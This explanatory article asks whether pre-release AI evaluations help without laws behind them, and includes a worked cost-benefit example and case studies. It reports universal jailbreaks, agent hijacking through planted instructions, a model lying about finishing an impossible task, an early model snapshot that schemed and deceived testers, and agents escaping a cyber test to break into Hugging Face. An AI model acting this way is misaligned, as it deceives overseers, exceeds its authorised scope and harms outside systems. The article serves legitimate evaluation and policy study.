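# Whether pre-deployment AI evaluations are useful without laws that act on their results

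## What is tested before release, and who decides what follows?

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before its developer, the company that trained it, releases it. Testers check whether the model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to behave badly, and whether its safeguards against harm hold up under attack. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because people have the least experience of what these models can do.

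Outside testing of AI models before release is a recent practice. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has let outsiders test unreleased models since GPT-4 in 2023. The British government set up the first state body to do this testing in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In most places, no law requires developers to let outsiders test their models or specifies what must happen after a bad result. People disagree about how much the tests achieve without such laws.

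People use the terms for AI testing loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for several related activities in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more sharply between evaluations and audits. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims, which ends in an assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit can include evaluations, but it also needs a claim or standard to check against. If an evaluator reported that a model had completed a hacking exercise, for example, an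 auditor would also check whether the developer had promised particular safeguards for a model of that ability, and whether those safeguards exist.

### What the tests measure

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its test results, and this one contains a clear example of each of the main things testers look for.

The first is capability, meaning what the model can do if someone tries hard to get it to. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a cyber range, a practice computer network built for attack exercises. The range simulated a company's network, and the full attack required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.4, never did. UK AISI judged that the model might be able to attack a small, weakly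 defended business network on its own once it had a foothold inside, but noted that the range lacked many of the defences found in real networks.

Other tests measure a model's tendencies, meaning what it does of its own accord. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception and sabotage, gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that was impossible to complete. The model lied about having finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo saw no deception in its other tests of this kind, and overall it found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the earlier models it was compared with.

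Testers also measure how strong a model's safeguards are. UK AISI's experts attacked the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with malicious hacking. After six hours they had a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four kinds of test: question sets marked by software, longer tasks in which the model uses tools, sessions in which specialists probe the model by hand (red-teaming), and studies that compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as a search engine. The automatic tests are quick and cover a lot of ground, but the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. The human studies come closest to real use but take too long to run for every danger.

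OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that the evaluator's final report state which claim the test was meant to support, which version of the model the testers used, and which tools and safeguards it had. It also recommends reporting the computing budget, how the testers drew out the model's best performance, and how they checked for distortions such as a model gaming the scoring. In one of UK AISI's cyber tests, a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, and the results were still rising at the highest budget tried.

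The AI Safety Institute (2024) stated when it started work that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". The later *Early lessons* explains that the science is too immature for tests to work as certification. An evaluation report is evidence, and someone other than the evaluator has to decide what to do about it.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most pre-release testing themselves. Their staff have the model from the start and don't need anyone's permission to test it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's own tests included an exercise in which the model searched for security flaws in real, widely used software over several days, with access that outsiders rarely get. Developers also recruit individual specialists. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported working with more than 100 external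 red-teamers before it launched GPT-4o.

Independent organisations, including companies and non-profits, also run tests. METR, a non-profit, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete without help. Apollo Research looks for deception, and Irregular, a company, tests hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says such outsiders can check a developer's conclusions using methods they choose themselves, and can add expertise or capacity that the developer lacks. The developer gives them access by contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company offers all of them payment, which some decline and which never depends on the result.

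The last kind of tester is a government institute. UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has state funding and knowledge of national security threats that a private evaluator would struggle to match. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. The institute tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. CAISI also tests models under agreements with their developers.

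### One result, followed through six steps

The jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 makes a convenient case, because OpenAI disclosed most of what happened to it.

OpenAI gave UK AISI two versions of the model, one representative of the version it planned to launch and one that refused fewer cyber requests. The second is necessary because refusals keep testers from seeing what a model can do. The institute has generally asked for more: the ability to switch safeguards on and off, permission to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. Without a law, the developer decides who gets access and how much. Another government can also interfere. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

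The evaluator chooses its methods, but the developer's launch date determines how much time it has. UK AISI tests in tiers, starting with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including reporting. If these turn up something surprising, the institute spends another week or two on manual testing. If that produces a serious finding, experts investigate further, which can take several weeks. No rule requires developers to wait for the later tiers.

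The evaluator decides what to record as a finding, but whether it counts as serious depends on a threshold. UK AISI has said that evaluators and developers still need a shared standard for which results are dangerous and which precautions each one calls for. For now, each developer uses its own safety framework, a published policy that matches results to precautions. OpenAI's framework has levels named High and Critical. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability but not Critical, partly because the model had failed to produce a complete working attack on well-protected real software.

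The developer learns the results first, and what the public learns depends on what the developer and the evaluator choose to publish. The evaluator may not be free to choose. For example, OpenAI requires contracted assessors to submit their publications for its approval. UK AISI planned from the start to publish only some of its results. In this case OpenAI published the finding in its system card, but neither it nor the evaluator would have broken a testing law if both had withheld it.

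(5) Decision. OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards. An internal committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then judged the cyber safeguards sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in its version of April 2025, that group only recommends. The company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All of these people answer to OpenAI. UK AISI has no vote, and its founding document says outright that it is not a regulator and bears no responsibility for a developer's decision to release. (OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was preparing another version of the framework, so the procedure may change.)

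The sixth step is to confirm that the repair works. UK AISI tried, but the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify the final safeguards. OpenAI also had other outside experts attack the model, and it reported that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. That gives some reassurance about the safeguards as a whole, but it is no substitute for repeating the attack that had succeeded. Where no law applies, the developer decides whether an outsider can make this check and whether to delay the launch until it is done.

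### Two duties that a law could impose

A law can impose either or both of two duties at different points in this sequence. An audit duty requires that outsiders test or audit a model or its developer, which takes at least part of the decision about access away from the developer. A response duty requires that something specific follow a concerning result, such as a repair, a delay or a second test. It affects the decision made after the result and the check that follows.

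| | No response duty | Response duty |
|---|---|---|
| **No audit duty** | The developer chooses whether outsiders test the model and what to do about the results. GPT-5.5 went through UK AISI's tests on these terms. | The developer may do all the testing itself, but must take a set action if it finds a concerning result. |
| **Audit duty** | The developer must let outsiders in. It may then release the model whatever they find. | The developer must let outsiders in, and must take a set action if they find a concerning result. |

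If a law requires developers to act on test results but doesn't require outside testing, a developer that tests less thoroughly will have fewer findings to act on. A law that requires outside testing but no response may only give the public better information about a model that is released unchanged. Brundage and colleagues favour audits, but add that they need meaningful standards and strong incentives for developers to comply with them. A law that only requires developers to hire an auditor doesn't provide either.

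Many AI rules create neither an audit duty nor a response duty. One example is a law that requires a developer to publish the results of its own tests, though such a law may put pressure on the developer in other ways.

### What a developer can do about a concerning result

The possible responses differ greatly in what they cost the developer. From cheapest to dearest, they run roughly as follows.

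- Patch a safeguard. The developer trains the model to refuse more reliably, or tightens the filters around it, as OpenAI did after the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. This takes engineering time and annoys some legitimate customers. OpenAI accepts that its monitors may flag useful defensive security work along with the attacks they are meant to catch.
- Restrict access. The model goes on sale, but its riskiest abilities are open only to some customers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme reserves them for people and companies whose identity it has checked, such as those who defend computer networks for a living. The developer pays for the checking and gives up some business from everyone else.
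- Delay. Revenue arrives later, and competitors may catch up in the meantime. A delay can begin well before a launch: eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cyber test.
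- Withhold. The developer never releases the model and forgoes the income it would have brought from customers. It may still use the model inside the company, so some of the danger can remain.

The order is approximate, since a week's delay may burden a developer less than a permanent restriction. A developer also cannot always choose the least burdensome response. A better filter can stop a known jailbreak, but it does little about a model that lies about having finished its work. That fault is in the model itself, and fixing it would probably require more training and a later launch. Without a response duty, the developer is also free to release the model unchanged, which imposes no immediate burden.

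## Why would a test need a law behind it?

Even if the law lets a developer release a model unchanged after a bad test result, the developer may still choose to repair it or hold it back. People who argue for a law worry that developers won't do this when it costs them a lot. Some evaluators share this worry, and one has listed what it thinks its work depends on.

### What Apollo Research assumed

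Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes how the firm expects its testing and auditing to make AI safer. It covers five kinds of audit, ranging from tests of an AI system to reviews of a developer's security and governance, and lists eight assumptions behind the plan. The first is that regulations require external, independent audits, and the second is that they require action after concerning evaluations.

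Apollo wanted audits to be mandatory because it didn't expect developers' voluntary support to last. In November 2023 it saw general support for safety audits inside the leading developers. But as models improve, they become both more profitable and more dangerous to release, which gives developers more reason to release them and auditors more reason to object. A developer that picks its own auditor can then pick a cheap and undemanding one. Apollo predicted a race to the bottom in the cost of audits, and therefore in safety. It thought that taking the choice of auditor away from developers would mostly prevent this, and that agreed standards and enforced regulations could also help. It also expected that if audits turned out to be slow and expensive, most developers wouldn't participate meaningfully unless regulation forced them to.

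Apollo wrote that "there is not much point in doing audits" if auditors' recommendations don't lead to anything that improves safety. Some developers will cooperate without a legal duty to respond to results, so the duty is mainly for those that won't. Apollo wanted regulation to tie specific interventions to particular results.

Apollo gave more than one answer to how badly the plan fails if these assumptions are false. In a list of the limits of auditing, it said it was "necessary" for auditors' recommendations to be able to stop a release, and noted that auditors could only advise at the time. In the same passage, it said enforcement powers would be needed in the long run, when more capable systems could cause catastrophes. When introducing its assumptions, Apollo concluded more mildly that if they are wrong, auditing may not be a good use of additional talent and time, or auditors may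 have to change their strategy considerably.

The milder conclusion makes sense because Apollo also described ways for audits to do good without stopping a release, such as by helping research. Without good tests, a developer might unknowingly release a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, so the developer's first attempt at making the system safe would have to succeed. Tests that catch the problem before release let the developer try again and learn which training methods work.

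Audits may also change norms. A developer that expects an audit, and expects to lose money or reputation if it fails, has a reason to be careful from the start. Auditors who work with several developers can compare their practices, pass on good ones and warn the leadership of a company that lags. Test results can also serve as evidence for policy. Apollo suggested that a demonstration of superhuman hacking, or of a model manipulating its users for money, might persuade officials and the public to support safety rules that don't yet exist.

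### The argument that the tests are worth little

Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Apollo's own assumptions to argue against it. Alfour has a stake in the question. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him as a co-founder of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, and an adviser to ControlAI, an AI policy non-profit. The post argues for a ban on superintelligence and recommends ControlAI to people who now fund or work on evaluations. One of its three main objections concerns the law.

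1. Apollo's plan assumes regulations that demand outside audits and regulations that demand action after concerning results.
2. No such regulations exist.
3. METR and UK AISI depend on the same thing, because their work only makes sense if companies may not deploy systems with dangerous capabilities.
4. So until the law bans dangerous capabilities, the evaluators' work is "not worth much."

Alfour adds that, as far as he knows, no outside evaluation has ever caused a model to be blocked, postponed or constrained before release. He also objects that evaluations put the burden of proof on the public, that evaluators are not independent of developers, and that evaluations draw effort away from campaigns for regulation.

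A reader commented on the post that regulations do exist, listing the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among others. These laws disprove the second premise if it means that there are no AI laws at all. But Alfour meant two particular duties, and a law can regulate AI developers without imposing either.

The third premise is weaker. To support it, Alfour quotes Apollo's suggestion that demonstrations of danger could convince people to propose regulation. But that describes how tests might help before any regulation exists, so it doesn't show that tests depend on regulation. He also quotes METR's aim of enabling good decisions about AI development and UK AISI's aim of informing policymaking. Good decisions could include a legal ban, but also a developer retraining a model or a government strengthening its own computer networks.

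Even if all three premises were true, Alfour's conclusion would follow only where nothing except a law would produce a response. Apollo's remark about audits having no point referred to recommendations that don't lead to safety improvements. A law is one way to get those improvements, but a developer may also make them voluntarily or because its customers insist.

He still has a serious point about the most direct use of a pre-deployment evaluation, which is to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. The research route lets a developer try again but doesn't make it do so, and the evidence route may take years to produce a law. If a developer would release the model whatever the testers found, the test doesn't protect anyone from that model. Judging how often this happens means asking what the developer would do after each possible result.

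### What makes a test worth something

Decision theorists' standard measure of a test's worth is called the value of information. It is how much better things would go, on average, if someone made a decision after seeing the test result than if the same person decided without it.

A test is useful only if at least one possible result would change the decision. A traveller who will carry an umbrella regardless of the forecast gains nothing by reading it, even if it is perfectly accurate.

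The developer usually decides whether to deploy an AI model, but much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people. A test result that would change society's preferred choice may therefore not change the developer's.

Tests can inform decisions other than whether to release an AI system to the public. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* recommends an audit before any change in an AI system's "affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. As with public release, a test before such a change is useful only if someone might decide against the change because of the results.

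### A worked example

Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A test catches 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Releasing the model brings a benefit of 10 units of money, and for simplicity the developer collects all of it. Releasing a dangerous model costs society, including the developer, 100 units. The developer bears 15 of that, through lost customers and lawsuits, for instance, and other people bear the remaining 85. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

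It helps to imagine 1,000 such models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Safe** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 flagged models, 80 are dangerous, so a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 47%. Most flagged models are still safe because safe models are far more common than dangerous ones.

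If the developer releases the model after a flag, it gains 10 and expects to lose 47% of 15, or about 7.1. That leaves it 2.9 ahead, so it releases the model, as it would have without a flag. Because the test doesn't change the decision, its value is 0 to both the developer and society.

The calculation is very different for society, because releasing a flagged model has an expected cost of about 47 (47% of 100) and a benefit of only 10. If a rule requires developers to hold back flagged models, society gives up a benefit of 10 on each of the 170 models held back, or 1,700, and avoids a cost of 100 on each of the 80 of them that are dangerous, or 8,000. The net gain is 6,300, so the test is worth 6.3 for each of the 1,000 models.

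The developer expects to make 8.5 per model without the rule and 8.0 with the test and the rule. If the law required only a response to test results, the developer would therefore be 0.5 better off not testing. Society gets the 6.3 only if the law requires both the test and the response.

### When the developer can fix the problem

Developers can often do something less drastic than holding a model back. Suppose a fix costs 3 and removes 90% of the harm. After a flag, the fix reduces the developer's expected loss from 7.1 to 0.7. That saves 6.4, which is more than the fix costs, so the developer pays for it without any law. Before the test, the developer wouldn't have paid for the fix, because the chance of danger was only 10% and the fix would have saved it 1.35.

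In this case the test is worth about 6.7 to society, slightly more than under the rule that held models back. The fix leaves some of the harm, but society keeps most of the benefit from the flagged models, more than half of which were safe without it. OpenAI's repairs after UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 were probably this kind of fix. The patch cost little compared with a lost launch, and a company that sells to businesses has its own reasons to keep hackers from misusing its product.

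A developer's response depends heavily on the price of the fix, though. If the fix costs more than about 6.4, the developer saves money by releasing the flagged model unfixed, and the value of the test drops back to 0. At a price of 7, for example, the developer won't buy the fix voluntarily. If a rule required flagged models to be either fixed or held, the developer would pay for the fix, because it would still make about 2.3 on the release. The test would then be worth about 6.0 to society. A response duty can therefore be useful without being a ban on release.

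Very cheap fixes create a different problem, because a test can lead the developer to skip them. Suppose the fix costs only 1. Without a test, the developer applies it to every model, since it saves 1.35 on average, more than it costs. With a test, the developer skips the fix for models that pass, because their chance of danger has fallen to 2.4% and the fix would save only about 0.3. But in every 1,000 models, the test misses 20 dangerous ones, which are now released without the fix. Society ends up about 1.0 per model worse off than if nobody had tested.

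Apollo Research warned that audits could do net harm by creating false confidence, and that developers might feel free to neglect their own safety work because they expected auditors to catch any problems. A law that only required tests would not remove these risks. One remedy is to require cheap precautions for every model, whatever its test results.

The same remedy can make a test less important. If the law required the fix that costs 3 on every model, society would gain 6.0 per model. Testing the models and fixing only those flagged would raise the gain to 6.7, mainly by saving the expense of fixing models that don't need it.

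### Liability and publicity

Things other than testing laws can also change a developer's choice. In the earlier case where no fix exists, the developer makes 2.9 by releasing a flagged model. Anything that takes more than 2.9 away from it for releasing such a model will cause it to hold the model back, and the test will again be worth 6.3.

If an outside evaluator publicly flags a model, customers may avoid it or insurers may charge more to cover it, which might deter the developer from releasing it. But the developer has a reason to hold the model back only if doing so avoids some of the loss. If the flag damages its reputation equally either way, the developer will still release the model. A developer will also want to keep the result private if it can, and may prefer not to commission the test if it can't.

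Liability makes the developer pay for harm its model does to others. In the example, the developer bears 15 of the 100. If courts raised this above about 21, it would hold back flagged models even without a testing law. The increase needed is fairly small because a model is much more likely to be dangerous once it has been flagged.

Partial liability can lead a developer to act on a test result but may not give it enough reason to run the test. If the developer bears 30 of the 100, it will hold back a flagged model, and the test is worth 6.3 to society but only 0.7 to the developer. If a good test costs 2, the developer will release the model untested. The test is worth as much to the developer as to society only if the developer bears the full 100. That is hard to arrange for the largest harms, since a company can't pay out more than it has. Apollo Research also warned that a developer might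 use its auditors as a legal shield after an accident. If passing an audit reduces what the developer has to pay, it weakens the incentive that liability was meant to create.

These gaps are a reason to combine the two approaches, a duty to test and a penalty for harm. Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, outlines a research project along these lines. She assumes that the regulator and the developer have different interests, and considers one mechanism to confirm that the developer runs regular evaluations and another to penalise harm. She hopes to learn whether a regulator could set the penalties so that developers choose to do as much evaluation as the regulator wants. The paper is a short plan and doesn't answer this question.

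| Situation after a flag | What the developer does | Value of the test to society |
|---|---|---|
| No law, no fix | Releases | 0 |
| No fix, and a rule that flagged models be held | Holds | 6.3 |
| No law, and a fix that costs 3 | Fixes and releases | 6.7 |
| No law, and a fix that costs 7 | Releases unfixed | 0 |
| A fix that costs 7, and a rule to fix or hold | Fixes and releases | 6.0 |
| No law or fix, but releasing a publicly flagged model costs the developer 4 | Holds | 6.3 |
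| No testing law or fix, but the developer is liable for 30 of the 100 | Holds | 6.3 |

A law matters most when the right response to a test result is expensive for the developer and most of the harm would fall on other people. Otherwise, a test can be valuable without one. Liability and publicity can partly substitute for a law by making the developer bear some of the harm, but only if a test takes place and its result doesn't stay secret.

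This supports a narrower claim than Alfour's. He is right about cases like the first row of the table, and those may include the most dangerous models, for which delay is the only adequate response. But he is wrong to extend the conclusion to evaluations in general, because many of the problems they find are easy to fix, and a developer that learns of one has its own reasons to fix it.

### What the example leaves out

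The example assumes that everyone knows how accurate the test is. With these numbers, the value of a rule that holds back flagged models is 9 times the difference between the share of dangerous models the test catches and the share of safe models it wrongly flags. At 80% and 10%, this gives 6.3. The rule would be worth 1.8 if the test caught 50% and wrongly flagged 30%, and nothing if the test flagged dangerous and safe models equally often, however strict the law. For real models, these shares are hard to establish. Apollo Research pointed out that tests of behaviour can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, not that it is absent, so evaluators may not learn how many dangerous models they have missed.

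A test may also become less accurate once people start to act on its results. Apollo expected developers to end up training their models to pass, directly or indirectly, and suggested keeping some tests secret from developers. It also worried that the models that pass every test might include those best at deceiving the testers. A legal duty to respond to results could make developers more likely to train their models to pass, because failing would have worse consequences.

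The example also assumes that the developer cares only about its own gains and losses. In real companies, some of the people with a say in whether to release a model would be horrified to cause a disaster. Their concern has the same effect as making the developer bear more of the harm. If the developer behaved as though it bore 25 of the 100, it would hold back flagged models in the example. But managers who think mainly about the next quarter may behave as though the developer bore less than 15.

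The example also counts only one use of the result. The same flag might help a government prepare its defences, show other developers what to look for, or give researchers a case to study. If so, the test has some value even where the table shows 0. Apollo described these indirect routes, which depend on the decisions of people other than the developer. They are hard to quantify, but a fair estimate of what evaluations are worth without a law has to allow for them.

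Finally, the example has no competitors. In reality, if a developer holds back a model, a rival may release a similar one. Holding back then loses the developer its customers and does little to protect the public. A law that covers all the competitors can deal with this problem, which one company can't solve through its own restraint.

An agreement among developers might deal with it too. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes proposed evaluations specific enough for developers to agree in advance to take a certain precaution if a model reaches a certain threshold. Each company would then feel less pressure to cut corners, since it could expect the others to observe the same limit. Barnes ran the project that became METR. On its early website, METR said it hoped safety standards could also make it harder for companies to proceed casually with dangerous models, reassure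 outsiders, and strengthen the incentive to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, calls such promises "if-then commitments". A developer might pledge, for example, that if its systems reach a given level of capability, it will pause the training of more powerful models until it has put certain safety measures in place. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. An if-then commitment resembles a response duty that a developer imposes on itself. It can make a test useful without a law by changing what the developer does after a flag, but only if the developer keeps its promise when doing so becomes expensive.

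## What do developers do about bad results when no law binds them?

Alfour claims that no outside evaluation has ever led a developer to block, postpone or constrain a model before release. Developers have changed filters, models and release plans after bad results many times, but it is harder to establish whose results led to the changes. If a developer's own staff found the problem, the case shows that testing can be useful without a law, but it doesn't show that outside testing can.

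Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who choose which outside findings to describe and have an obvious reason to describe the ones they fixed. Even the government testers tend to refer people to the companies. After OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about their work with CAISI and UK AISI in 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credited the centre's research with "concrete security improvements" and directed readers to the two companies' blog posts. UK AISI did the same. Quick repairs are therefore probably overrepresented in the public record compared with ignored warnings. The record may also leave out models that developers quietly dropped, since a company has little reason to announce a product it decided not to sell.

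### Repairs that cost little

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped a CAISI team understand how the system was built, and the team then attacked the released product in July 2025.

The team found two new security flaws. At first it thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

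CAISI supplied the decisive result, since OpenAI had released the product with the flaws in it. But because that result came after release, the case is not evidence for or against Alfour's claim, which is about changes before release.

UK AISI's work is better evidence. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the models with some restrictions removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so UK AISI could attack others separately. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again.

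UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its usage policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that separate harmful content from harmless. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards as a whole were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker who tried the same thing.

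The public benefited somewhat less than the number of reports suggests. OpenAI pointed out that the institute had information and access that real attackers don't, so some of the weaknesses would have been much harder for attackers to find. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the repairs it finished before each launch.

OpenAI made some repairs to ChatGPT Agent before launching it. VentureBeat reported that 16 outside researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts to get past the product's protections. Sixteen of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and its engineers used the findings to write and deploy these fixes. OpenAI had recruited the researchers itself, so they were less independent than a government institute.

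Anthropic has described similar work, which the lawyer Tom Whittaker summarises in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against misuse, and found universal jailbreaks, ways of disguising harmful requests, and other weaknesses. Anthropic improved particular filters and changed the system's architecture, which suggests that it was willing to do more than fix individual weaknesses.

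UK AISI's measurements over a longer period are consistent with these accounts. Its first report on trends in frontier AI, covered in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, found that testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. But finding a universal jailbreak took them several hours, up from minutes several generations of models earlier. Outside testing can't account for all of this increase, because developers were also strengthening safeguards on their own initiative.

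These cases refute Alfour if by "constrained" he meant limits on what people can get a model to do, since UK AISI's findings led to stronger filters, but not if he meant limits on who may use a model or on whether the developer sells it at all. The repairs were easy ones that a developer has its own reasons to make without a law, and OpenAI did not report moving a launch date for any of them.

### Models that developers restricted or held back

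The closest an outside evaluator has come to stopping a release was with Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of the model, saved before training was complete. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card that the snapshot had schemed and deceived so often in these tests that Apollo advised against deploying it publicly or internally. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to a training problem that it had since largely corrected, and released a later version instead.

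Here an outside evaluator recommended against release, and the developer did not release that version. But developers don't normally release early snapshots, so Anthropic may have given up nothing by following the advice. The case would be much stronger if Anthropic had moved its launch date because of Apollo's warning, or if Apollo had tested the final version and withdrawn its objection. There is no public sign that either happened. At most, the case shows that Apollo clearly warned Anthropic while there was still time to change the model, and that Anthropic chose to publish the warning.

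Anthropic made a more expensive decision in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Nobody has reported that an outside evaluation prompted this. Other developers have since made similar choices. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by Futurum Group, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each kept their most cyber-capable configurations off general sale and offer them only to vetted customers. The firm's analysts tell businesses that the models they can buy are therefore a step behind what the developers know their models can do. The three competitors accepted this limit although no law required it, but they still earn something from the customers they admit.

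The best-documented case of a costly response by a developer is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the level above High in its safety framework. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

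OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which the company's security experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version, so they asked the model to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate exercise, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into much greater control.

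The outside evidence was less alarming. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns hardened targets, so if OpenAI had relied on Irregular alone, it could have argued that Astra fell short of the threshold. OpenAI's own staff produced the decisive result, which warranted more caution than Irregular's did.

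The restrictions that followed were substantial. OpenAI released Astra in September to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). The limits on its hacking ability lasted longer. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed only 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack on a software flaw, compared with 92% for customers in a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. In a separate test of more advanced work, even these customers got complete help with only 3.5% of requests.

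OpenAI also put substantial resources into precautions. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new safeguards until the work did. It extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to nearly all uses of Astra where the model operates tools, which OpenAI said took a significant amount of computing. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run the model under attack, not counting the models attacking it.

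Test results were only part of the reason the company did all this. In July, AI agents had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach and OpenAI later confirmed where the agents had come from. OpenAI introduced its first set of strict controls after this incident and strengthened them when it realised that Astra might be Critical. A recent public accident gives a developer more reason to be careful than a worrying test result alone.

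Later in September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to unsanctioned attacks of the kind that UK AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has confirmed that the institute's work played a part. The decision may have cost OpenAI several weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of its product, because it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by mid-November.

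These cases show that developers sometimes hold back a model even when no law makes them. They are weaker evidence that outside testing is useful without such a law, because in all of them except the Claude Opus 4 snapshot, the developers appear to have acted on their own results. That may simply be because developers do most of the testing. Managers may also find it easier to accept an expensive recommendation from colleagues than from an outside body that saw the model for a few days.

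### Models released despite an outsider's concerns

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 although UK AISI, which had broken the model's safeguards, had been unable to check the final repair. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that this was no longer acceptable for models that pose real risks to national security. The first claim is too strong because OpenAI also had results from other outside experts, although it reported those results itself.

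UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra are a harder case because they concern the model's own behaviour. Before the release, the institute examined whether Astra would attack targets outside a hacking test. It put the model into simulations of difficult tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and people Astra dealt with, so nothing real was at risk.

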